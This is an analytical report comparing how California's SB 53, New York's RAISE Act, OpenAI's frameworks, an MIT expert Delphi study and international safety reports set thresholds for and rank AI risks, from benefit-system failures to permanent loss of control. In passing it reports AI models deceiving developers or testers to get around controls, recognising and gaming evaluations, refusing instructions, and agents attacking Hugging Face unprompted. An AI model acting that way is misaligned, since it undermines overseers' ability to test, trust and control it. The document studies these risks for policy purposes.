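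New York's legislature originally set the RAISE Act's harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor then negotiated amendments that based the Act largely on California's law. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

A single company can use two different thresholds for catastrophic harm. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document showing how it complies with California's law and the EU's Code, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own approach. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the new document uses California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion. A cyberattack that killed 200 people would therefore be catastrophic under that document but fall below the "thousands" in the Preparedness Framework.

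Either deaths or dollar losses can meet each threshold, so each implies a dollar value per life. At $10 million per life, California's 50 deaths equal $500 million, which is within a factor of two of its property damage figure. OpenAI's two figures are further apart. At the same value per life, 2,000 deaths equal $20 billion, but "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, so a purely economic harm must be about ten times as large as a lethal one before OpenAI counts it as severe.

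All these thresholds are far below extinction, which would kill about 8 billion people. That is 160 million times as many as an incident that kills 50, and 4 million times as many as one that kills 2,000. Lawmakers presumably don't think 51 deaths matter as much as the end of humanity, and a low threshold has the advantage of covering smaller incidents from which people can learn. But SB 53 contains no guidance on how a developer should divide a safety budget between preventing incidents that kill dozens of people and preventing extinction.

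### The three harms against the tests

OpenAI's tests and California's definition would probably treat the three harms as follows.

| Test | A: benefits stopped | B: work and power concentrated | C: control lost for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes, through self-improvement |
| Measurable | Yes, by auditing the program | Not by testing any one model | Partly |
| Severe | No | Yes, in dollars | Yes |
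| Net new | No | Probably | Yes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Instantaneous | Neither at first | Irremediable |
| California's definition | No | No | Yes |

A does not meet OpenAI's criteria for size or novelty. If each claimant lost $20,000, the damage would reach $200 billion only with 10 million claimants, and the harm would not be net new because an old statistical program could cause it. Under SB 53, A could meet the casualty figure if more than 50 people became seriously ill for lack of money, but it would still not qualify, because a program that miscalculates benefits is not helping with a weapon, committing a crime or escaping control.

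B is much larger. Its cost in the earlier illustration, $34 trillion, is 170 times OpenAI's minimum for severe harm. But B doesn't at first meet OpenAI's requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable, because jobs and bargaining power disappear gradually, and in the early years governments can still use taxes and competition law to repair the damage. By the tenth year B might qualify as irremediable, but safeguards on a new model would then come too late to prevent it.

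California's wording excludes B more firmly, because no single incident causes it and a lost salary isn't property damage. The same wording could also exclude deaths that accumulate slowly across separate incidents. If a hundred separate AI failures killed 40 people each, 4,000 people would die, but none of the failures would meet the threshold.

C far exceeds the severity threshold, but under both the framework and the statute it has the same formal status as a much smaller disaster.

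### Does a line have to be measurable?

The best argument for numerical thresholds is that they are enforceable. A company with a duty to avoid "serious harm to society" can always argue that it has complied, whereas a court can apply a threshold of fifty casualties. A limit set in advance is also harder to explain away when a release is due. Astra's rating supports this, since OpenAI had defined Critical 16 months before it had a valuable model that met the definition.

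OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, calls for common thresholds across the industry and argues that shared standards would stop careful developers from losing ground to careless ones. It suggests basing the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Regulators could check a model's perplexity before any harm occurred. But perplexity measures general ability, so someone would still have to decide what level is dangerous, and two models with the same perplexity could behave very differently.

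Applying the legal thresholds also requires judgment. Before an incident, developers can only forecast casualties, and SB 53 doesn't specify the probability at which a risk becomes "material". One developer might treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of 51 deaths as material while another ignores it. OpenAI's ratings likewise combine test scores with what the company calls holistic judgment, and its leaders can reject the advice of its internal safety group.

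Enforceability is a good reason to require measurement before imposing a penalty, but a much weaker reason not to monitor a danger at all. California's law itself requires developers to report certain incidents without setting a casualty threshold. For example, they must report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such reports can reveal an early sign of C before any damage occurs.

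The main obstacle to setting a threshold for B is deciding whom to hold responsible, because most of the firms that contributed would have broken no rule. Measurement is less of an obstacle, since a law could, for example, require action if labour's share of national income fell below 50%. A threshold for B would have to bind governments, whereas SB 53 and the companies' policies bind only AI developers.

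## The MIT Delphi study: how 272 experts ranked 24 risks

California and OpenAI give special treatment to harms above a threshold, 50 casualties for California and thousands for OpenAI, but these thresholds don't measure how likely each risk is to cause such harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 people who study or manage AI risks to estimate that likelihood for 24 risks, ranging from biased decisions to AI that pursues its own goals. Because the experts used one scale for all 24, the study compares operational, transformative and existential risks more directly than any of the laws or company policies do.

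### Where the list came from

The 24 risks come from the AI Risk Repository, a public database that the MIT AI Risk Initiative maintains. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2026) built it by retrieving more than 17,000 articles, asking experts for suggestions, and extracting 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. They classified the risks by cause and by kind of harm. The classification by cause records whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. The classification by kind of harm has seven domains, divided into 24 narrower groups, which are the risks in the Delphi study.

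Risks have to be sorted before they can be ranked because people use the same word for different problems. "Privacy" can mean that a model leaks its training data or that a government watches its citizens, so two experts who disagree about how important it is may have different harms in mind.

Neither classification ranks the risks. Counting how many frameworks include each risk wouldn't rank them either, because the count mostly reflects what earlier writers had thought of. For example, only 7% of the frameworks include risks from many AI systems interacting, yet about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages during the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026.

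### How the panel worked

The Delphi method collects expert opinion through repeated anonymous ratings with feedback in between. In September 2025 the experts rated the risks and could explain their answers. In October they saw how everyone else had answered, read the unsigned comments and could revise their ratings. They repeated this in November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

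Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the others by reputation, and the comments can clear up misunderstandings. One expert rated schools and universities "minimally vulnerable" to risks from AI systems interacting with each other, then changed the rating to "highly vulnerable" after reading what others wrote. But the final ratings don't show how often experts changed their ratings because of a good argument and how often because they were outnumbered.

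The panel came from 37 countries, though 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. Nearly half worked at universities, and only nine worked at frontier AI companies. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues say the bank had no influence on the analysis.

For each risk, the experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm to show how likely each level was between 2025 and 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, publishes the full scale, which has ten columns for different kinds of harm. Three of the columns read roughly as follows.

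| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1–100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
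| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

If a risk could do several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that applied. The score for each risk is the average level, weighted by probability. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic harm. Multiplying the number of each level by its probability and adding the results gives

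0.20 + 0.60 + 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.25 = 2.55.

### The top of the list

The table shows the five highest-scoring risks, plus misalignment, the study's category for AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With mitigations | Experts naming it a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
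| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | Outside the top five |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | Outside the top five |
| Misalignment | Below 3.44 | About 17% | 9% | Outside the top five |

Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth, so the order within the top five means very little. The probabilities are also uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 8.9% to 18.1% for false information. These intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, but they don't measure the experts' accuracy.

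Surprisingly, misalignment has a lower severity score than false information, even though its chance of catastrophe is higher. Saeri and colleagues report that this chance falls by eight percentage points to 9% with mitigations, which implies about 17% without them, well above the figure for false information. The scores differ from this order because they are averages that count each step between severity levels as one point. Measured in money, each of the middle levels is a hundred times as bad as the one below, and the step from severe to catastrophic is even larger.

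An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the experts give two risks these probabilities:

| Risk | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5% | 10% | 30% | 42% | 13% | 3.48 |
| Y | 15% | 15% | 28% | 25% | 17% | 3.14 |

X has the higher score because it will almost certainly do some harm. If a severe outcome costs $1 billion and a catastrophic one $1 trillion, both in the middle of their ranges, X has an expected loss of about $130 billion and Y about $170 billion. Nearly all of each total comes from catastrophic outcomes. A ranking by expected loss should therefore use the chance of catastrophe rather than average severity. By that measure, misalignment ranks above false information and roughly level with competitive dynamics.

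Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference because they didn't ask the experts for a combined probability and the risks are probably correlated. If the catastrophes overlapped completely, the combined chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest estimate for any single risk.

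### What mitigation changes

Mitigations lowered the average severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The risk from competitive dynamics, meaning races between companies or countries that lead them to release unsafe systems, fell the most. Its chance of catastrophe dropped by more than half, to 7%, below that of misalignment.

Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment. The last three are social or environmental problems that better-behaved models wouldn't solve. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that build AI are the best placed to profit from it.

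These falls support only a loose guess about how tractable each risk is. A risk that starts at 21% has more room to fall than one that starts at 12%. The experts also had different policies in mind, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short. They worried that a figure such as a share of GDP would influence the answers without meaning much to anyone. One expert imagined mandatory tests before release and controls on computing power. Another, writing about misalignment, attributed much of the improvement to slower AI progress, which many governments would not consider pragmatic.

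The study also has no information on cost. A ten-point fall is a bargain at $1 billion but may not be worth $10 trillion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they ranked the risks by perceived danger and left cost-benefit analysis to others.

### Severity and concern

The experts also named up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation, disinformation and influence campaigns (22.1%), and then dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality, which tied at 21.6%. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have received at most 12.5%, so even the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been by chance.

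Overreliance on AI had the largest reported gap between the two rankings, placing eighth as a concern but 20th in severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts, who could all vote for any concern, may have chosen risks outside their fields that were in the news, or may have cared about something the severity scale leaves out.

The written comments support the second explanation, at least for some experts. One chose overreliance over risks that institutions would probably bring under control, because they considered it hard to prevent and perhaps impossible to reverse. Another chose the loss of human agency because the best opportunities to avoid the worst outcomes might fall within the next five years, even if the outcomes come later. The first expert ranked by tractability and reversibility, and the second by urgency. The severity scale measures none of these well, and only its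 environmental column grades damage by whether it can be reversed.

For nearly every risk, the panel also rated AI users and the wider public as highly or extremely vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility for dealing with it to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose models. The claimants in harm A fit this pattern, since they bear the loss but can't inspect the program that caused it. Saeri and colleagues see this separation between who is vulnerable and who is responsible as a reason not to rely on voluntary action, because a developer that slows down for safety bears the burden while everybody else gets most of the benefit.

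### What the top level conceals

The study's main weakness for the dispute over existential risk is that its scale stops at catastrophe. A disaster that kills two million people and one that kills eight billion both score five. Suppose two risks each have a 20% chance of catastrophe. If the first happens, it always kills two million people, so its expected toll is 400,000. If the second happens, it usually kills two million too, but one time in twenty it kills everyone. Both risks get the same score, although the second has an expected toll of about 80 million, roughly 200 times higher.

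The ways of reaching the top level are not equivalent either. If a life is valued at $10 million, a million deaths amount to a loss of $10 trillion. That is a hundred times the financial threshold of $100 billion, which is about a third of one per cent of annual US GDP. Saeri and colleagues say that authoritarian lock-in might belong with more than 100 million deaths instead of one million. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after pilot testers pointed out that some risks already do that much damage every year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't fall into any level.

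A 20% chance of "catastrophe" may therefore mean a 20% chance of very expensive cybercrime, or of many smaller losses that add up. One expert doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the damage from discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. Such losses would never count as catastrophic under California's law, which requires the harm to come from a single incident.

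A capped scale has the most trouble with improbable but enormous harms. The panel rated the welfare of AI systems, and one expert thought it more than 99.999% likely that there was nothing to worry about. But if machines could suffer, the expert added, people might cause far more suffering than all factory farming has. If the remaining one chance in 100,000 goes to the top level, the average severity is

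0.99999 × 1 + 0.00001 × 5 = 1.00004,

which is barely distinguishable from no risk. Bostrom would multiply the small probability by the vast harm, and critics of fanaticism would object to exactly that step. The scale settles their dispute in the critics' favour simply by having no sixth level. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts because the scale had no column for harm to AI systems, and they ask readers not to treat its low ratings as a verdict.

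The five-year horizon has a similar effect. Saeri and colleagues chose it as a compromise, since a shorter period would have limited the experts to current systems and a longer one would have added a lot of guesswork. The horizon suits A, which can happen at any time. Whether C can happen by 2030 depends on when superintelligence arrives, and forecasts of that differ by decades. An expert who expects it around 2050 could believe C is the greatest danger humanity faces and still give it almost no points.

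### Different judges and overlapping risks

Except when asked about their top concerns, the experts rated only risks in their own fields. The number who claimed expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Environmental harm's place beside dangerous capabilities, at 12% after mitigations, therefore depends on 34 specialists, who may have given high ratings more readily than the other groups did. People often specialise in a danger because they think it important, which probably raises all the figures, though not necessarily by the same amount.

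Averages are also sensitive to a few very worried experts. If 15 of 20 experts put a risk at 3% and the other five put it at 60%, the average is about 17%, even though most of the group thinks the risk is small. Saeri and colleagues found the sharpest disagreement over the most extreme outcomes, especially for risks with no track record, such as misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation. The average of about 17% for misalignment may therefore not reflect what a typical expert believes.

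The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under dangerous capabilities or under weapons and cyberattacks. The study places harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could also come from misalignment or accident. A takeover by a superintelligence would fit misalignment, dangerous capabilities, loss of human agency and perhaps the category for interacting systems. Experts worried about a takeover could have split their votes for top concern among these categories, which may partly explain why misalignment missed the top five.

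Some of the 24 risks cause others. Competitive dynamics, for example, do little damage until a company releases something unsafe, and that damage also falls under another category. One expert gave lack of transparency a low rating for this reason, while another named competitive dynamics a top concern because so many other risks follow from them. Both judgments make sense, but the first expert was rating the harm a risk does directly and the second was rating its contribution to other risks. A risk that contributes to many others may be the best place to intervene even if it does no separate damage.

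Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies, and call 10% a convenient reference level for comparing the risks. They base their claim that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would usually count as "intolerable" on American guidelines for dam safety, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* repeats the claim for general readers. Engineers can draw on records of past dam failures and model the flood, but this study relies on expert judgment, and a small change in the wording of its scale could have moved some risks across the 10% line. The ratings are a good reason to investigate these dangers and prepare for them, but a weak basis for a rule that applies automatically at 10%. The same difficulty underlies Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to using such probabilities in policy.

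### Why other surveys give other answers

Other groups' estimates of the chance of the worst outcomes range from a fraction of one per cent to almost a third. One of the best-known exercises is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, published in 2023, in which specialists and superforecasters made forecasts and debated them. The table lists its figures, as Saeri and colleagues quote them, beside estimates from the sources cited earlier.

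| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT panel, misalignment specialists | Misaligned AI kills over a million people, costs over $100 billion or does comparable harm | 2030 | About 17% |
| Persuasion Tournament | AI catastrophe on a stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths | 2030 | 0.01–0.35% |
| Forecasters in Philip Tetlock's project | AI kills about a billion people | 2030 | Below 0.5% |
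| The same forecasters | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | Below 5% |
| Persuasion Tournament | Human extinction from AI | End of the century | About 3% |
| Superforecasters and other experts, cited by Carissa Véliz | Human extinction from AI | End of the century | 0.38% |
| Nine expert forecasters, cited by Véliz | AI catastrophe kills most of humanity | 2200 | 30.5% |

The definition of the outcome seems to matter most. The MIT study's figure for misalignment is about fifty times the highest tournament figure for the same year, but the disaster it describes can involve 800 times fewer deaths, or none. Saeri and colleagues attribute their higher numbers to this looser definition. The respondents were different too, so it is unclear how much of the gap the definition explains. For a milder outcome, a thousand deaths or $200 billion in losses, the MIT study's results roughly agreed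 with those of a public forecasting site, to within a factor of ten.

The time horizon also affects the ranking. Tetlock's forecasters gave an upper limit ten times as high for 2050 as for 2030, for the same number of deaths. A survey that looks ahead only to 2030 will therefore favour harms that are already happening, such as fraud and false information, over harms whose probability rises later. If the MIT panel had answered the same questions for 2050, misalignment might well have ranked higher, though inequality and unemployment might have too.

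The choice of respondents could explain most of the difference between 3% and 0.38% for extinction this century. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists in a danger often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They accept that their panel may be less well calibrated than good forecasters, but they needed people who could tell 24 technical risks apart. However, Todd found that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than the experts did. A superforecaster's record deserves a lot of weight on the frequency of wars or pandemics, but how much it deserves on AI is less clear.

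Wording can change the answer even when respondents share a profession and are judging nearly the same outcome. In the survey that Jones used, two wordings produced medians of 5% and 10%. Researchers in the survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026 estimated the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment without comparing it with discrimination or unemployment, so even the quarter who put the probability at 25% or more might not rank that outcome first.

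The estimates in the table don't contradict each other. A person could consistently believe that misaligned AI has a 17% chance of doing $100 billion of damage by 2030, a 0.3% chance of killing 800 million people by then and a 3% chance of ending humanity this century. But how alarming AI looks depends largely on which number is quoted. A ranking built from numbers with different definitions and dates would be useless.

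### The three harms on the panel's scale

Harm A is closest to the study's category for AI that performs unreliably. The loss of $400 million assumed earlier would make A "severe", one step below human extinction. If the loss doesn't count because the agency repays the money, A is "substantial" because it violates the rights of thousands of people. At the higher estimate, it would take 250 failures like A to reach the catastrophic level. That is possible over five years if many agencies are automated, and the panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations.

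Harm B combines two categories, "power centralisation" and "inequality and unemployment". Once complete, it easily reaches the top level, since it costs trillions of dollars and may lock in the rule of a few. The study's five-year horizon probably lowers its rating, because a decade-long change would be only half finished by then. Even so, power centralisation ranked fourth in severity and second among the experts' concerns, and each of B's categories still had an 11% chance of catastrophe after mitigations.

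Harm C reaches the top level by definition, but the study contains no probability for it. The figure for misalignment covers everything from a costly accident to the end of humanity, and nobody asked the experts how they would divide it between those outcomes. Their comments suggest they would have divided it very differently from one another. One expected many narrow systems to do moderate damage and thought a single superintelligence was unlikely within five years. Another thought that by 2030 models could do a week or two of skilled work unaided, enough for a sustained attack on critical infrastructure.

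If misalignment stands in for C, power centralisation ranks slightly above it. The panel gave power centralisation an 18% chance of catastrophe and misalignment about 17%, or 11% and 9% after mitigations. These gaps are too small to establish which risk the experts considered worse, since about 80 people rated one and about 125 rated the other. The panel also finished in November 2025, eight months before AI agents attacked Hugging Face without instructions from any person, and some members may have changed their minds since.

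## Two international reports: ranking by urgency and declining to rank

The MIT panel scored each of 24 risks, and those scores cause much of the difficulty in using its ranking. Two international reports from 2026 cover many of the same dangers without scoring them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) sorts risks by how soon people must act and how far the consequences could reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into three groups but does not rank them overall.

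Zeng Yi, of Renmin University of China, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led their report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. The contributors include staff of Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent as well as European safety researchers, but the report doesn't represent the official position of any country or company. It covers the most capable AI models and the agents and robots built on them, but not military uses.

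### Five areas of harm

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh sort risks by their main impact.

| Area | Example | Evidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Scammers imitate the voices of senior American officials | Many incidents; strong for fraud and cyberattacks | Substantial harm now |
| Information integrity | A fake video in which an Irish presidential candidate withdraws | False content keeps spreading; detection is unreliable | Substantial harm now, with a growing reach |
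| Critical systems | Banks that all depend on the same few AI suppliers | More high-risk uses; rising risk of failure | Increasing harm, possibly significant |
| Social cognition and structure | Fewer jobs for the young; pupils who rely on AI | Effects still emerging | Limited now, but accumulating |
| Catastrophic and existential | Loss of control over a superintelligence | Mostly tests of models and expert judgement | Early harms now; potentially severe |

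The evidence in the fourth row is suggestive. The Bank of Korea found that employment among people aged 15–29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and that 268,000 of those jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. Employment among people in their fifties rose in the same industries. But the bank couldn't separate AI's effect from other changes in hiring. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students, those who used an AI tutor that could give away the answers did better on practice work. In exams without the tutor, they scored about 17% lower than students who had never used one.

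The fifth area is wider than existential risk. It covers widespread consequences that are difficult to reverse and might threaten humanity's survival, so a disaster that takes thirty years to repair falls in the same category as extinction. The report also counts a system as superintelligent even if it only matches the best humans in important fields, which could happen well before it far exceeds them.

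### What the evidence can show

The assessments rest on three kinds of evidence: tests of models, records of incidents, and the judgement of experts and institutions.

In controlled tests, agents with network access and explicit instructions have carried out multi-step attacks on practice networks that had no active defences. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh add that models can't yet complete a whole attack on a well-defended target, citing OpenAI's July assessment of GPT-5.6. That claim looks out of date, because OpenAI has since given Astra its Critical rating for cyber abilities.

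The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses a program to collect and sort media reports of AI incidents and hazards. It had about 2,700 records for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025 and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. The rise may partly reflect more press attention.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh conclude that the most pressing current concerns are misuse, false information and failures in critical systems. They say that people don't yet understand what could trigger an existential catastrophe, and that its likelihood is uncertain.

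The conclusion is reasonable as a description of the present, though the kind of evidence used made it likely from the start. Incident counts can include harms such as scams but never an extinction. Tests might reveal some of the abilities a system would need to cause harm C, permanent loss of control to a superintelligence, but they can't show whether it would use those abilities against people. The case for C therefore relies most on expert judgement, which is harder to check than incident counts or test results.

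### Two axes and four responses

Because of this, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh don't set priorities by current harm alone. They place each situation on two axes:

- **Urgency** depends on how often the harm already occurs, how fast it can spread and how little time people have to intervene.
- **Potential consequences** depend on how many people or systems the harm could reach, how long it could last and whether anyone could reverse it.

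The combinations lead to four responses.

| | Local and easily corrected | Widespread, lasting or hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **More urgent** | Rapid response: share reports between platforms, warn the people at risk and help victims | Pre-deployment safeguards: test for dangerous abilities, restrict or postpone release, and keep the means to take over, roll back or shut down |
| **Less urgent** | Routine management: quality checks, human review and user feedback | Long-term monitoring: track the effects on different groups, and adjust training and teaching |

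Two situations from the same area can fall in different cells. A voice-cloning scam that takes one family's savings requires a rapid response, while a model that could help somebody attack a national power grid requires safeguards before release. A situation can also move from one cell to another. A danger seen only in laboratories can spread as more people get the technology, and better safeguards can return a risk to routine management.

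The consequences axis includes reversibility, which makes it better suited to existential risk than a simple count of victims. But it omits how badly each person suffers, so a lasting nuisance for millions could outrank the eviction of a few thousand tenants. Neither axis includes the probability of a harm that has never happened, and Bostrom's grid omits this too.

### Less pressing, but first in time

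An existential risk can therefore rank low among today's concerns and still call for the strictest precautions. Similarly, burglaries are far more common than dam failures, but engineers still inspect a dam before anyone fills the reservoir.

It is less clear why C belongs in the cell for pre-deployment safeguards. No superintelligence is doing harm now, so C scores zero on frequency of harm. It could score very high on speed and on how little time there would be to intervene, but there is no rule for combining the three parts of urgency. An official who gave the most weight to frequency would put C under long-term monitoring, and one who didn't expect superintelligence until 2050 might do the same.

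The executive summary avoids the problem by dropping urgency as a condition and requiring safeguards before deployment whenever the consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also treat superintelligence as a special case. They note that humanity has no rigorous scientific guarantee that it could control such a system, and they want caution in research, deployment and use until developers have established adequate safety and control. Their advice on C is therefore firmer than their grid implies.

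The advice depends on tests that work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise a test and exploit loopholes in it. A check at deployment may also come too late, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed.

Governments are poorly prepared for this work too. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined public information on 24 countries and found that most were fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical safety, evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% of them had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling what AI systems may do and how people deploy them. So the response C requires is among those governments are least able to carry out.

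### A list without an order

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* grew out of the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts guided the work, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It groups risks mainly by how they arise:

- **Malicious use** covers crime and fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
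- **Malfunctions** cover unreliable systems and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks** cover effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

This scheme classes loss of control as a malfunction, along with chatbots inventing facts or writing faulty code. The grouping makes sense by cause, since in each case a system does something its developers didn't intend. It doesn't indicate severity, because the same category covers everything from minor errors to human extinction. The labels also conflict with European law, under which loss of control over the most advanced models is a systemic risk.

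Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* summarises how the report's writers treat loss of control, which they describe as a hypothesised situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is very costly or impossible. They note that experts differ greatly on its likelihood, and that some find it implausible while others think it likely enough to take seriously. Describing the disagreement prevents a few very worried experts from raising an average, as they may have done in the study by Saeri and colleagues, but it doesn't give governments a probability to use in calculations.

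The writers had to bring together the scientific evidence without recommending particular policies. An overall ranking would have come close to a recommendation, because it requires deciding how much future people count and how to compare a lost job with a lost life, and scientific evidence can't settle either question. The contributors would also have struggled to agree on an order. The writing group includes Sayash Kapoor, who puts existential risk from superintelligence last, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who thinks smaller harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. The senior advisers include Arvind Narayanan, Kapoor's co-author, and Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who has warned of human extinction.

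Even an unranked list caused some dissent. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an earlier edition, records that Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member of the advisory panel, found the tone too negative and considered the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

Choosing what to include is also a kind of ranking. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly because uncertainty is high there and partly because other bodies, such as a new United Nations panel, cover the broader concerns. The division of labour is sensible, but a minister who read only the 2026 edition could easily conclude that discrimination had become less important.

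### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive proof may leave society exposed to serious harm.

An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that a danger has a 10% chance of being real and would then cost $1 trillion. A safeguard costs $10 billion and is sure to prevent the loss. Acting now is worth

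0.1 × $1,000 billion − $10 billion = $90 billion.

A government that waits will learn whether the danger is real, and will pay for the safeguard only if it is. If the evidence arrives in time, waiting is worth

0.1 × ($1,000 billion − $10 billion) = $99 billion.

Waiting is better by $9 billion, but only if the evidence arrives in time. If the chance that it comes too late is more than about 9%, the government should act now.

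Now suppose an early safeguard has a 50% chance of working, a useless one would stay in place permanently, and waiting would show which safeguard works. Acting now is then worth only $40 billion. It is still better than waiting if the chance of late evidence is higher than the value in the table.

| | Loss of $1 trillion | Loss of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Early safeguard sure to work | 9% | 0.1% |
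| Early safeguard has an even chance of working | 60% | 50% |

For a very large loss like C, the cost of the safeguard hardly matters. The government should act early if evidence arriving too late is more likely than the early measure being useless. Two people can therefore agree that C would be the worst possible harm but disagree about acting now, because only one expects clear warnings.

The bottom row assumes that nobody can replace a bad measure. If officials can revise it when better evidence arrives, acting early becomes much more attractive. The review dates and repeated reassessment that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend therefore weaken the dilemma. "If-then" commitments such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also weaken it by letting a company postpone some of the burden until the evidence appears, provided that its tests detect a dangerous ability in time.

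### China's five levels

The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which China's national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) published in September 2025, does grade risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on the AI's intelligence and on the setting and scale of its use. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) note that this version added labour-market effects and the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction.

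Officials can observe these factors before any harm occurs, which is an advantage over counting incidents. But scale could mislead them about C. If scale means the number of users, an unreleased model scores very low, even though unreleased models have already attacked outside companies.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) keeps the same three factors. Early signs of C are spread across its three lists of risks. Escape from human control is listed among "derivative" risks, along with effects on society and the environment. Models that deceive testers or refuse instructions come under inherent risks, and agents that start cyberattacks on their own come under risks of application.

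The framework is non-binding guidance. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), calls it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI, told CNA for *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese and American experts largely agree about what the risks are but frame and prioritise them differently.

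### The three harms in both reports

| Harm | World Internet Conference | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|
| A: benefits stopped | Critical systems; routine management at first, then rapid response once payments stop | Malfunctions, as a reliability problem |
| B: work and power concentrated | Social and structural risks; long-term monitoring | Systemic risks, mainly through jobs and autonomy |
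| C: control lost for good | Catastrophic and existential risks; pre-deployment safeguards | Malfunctions, as loss of control |

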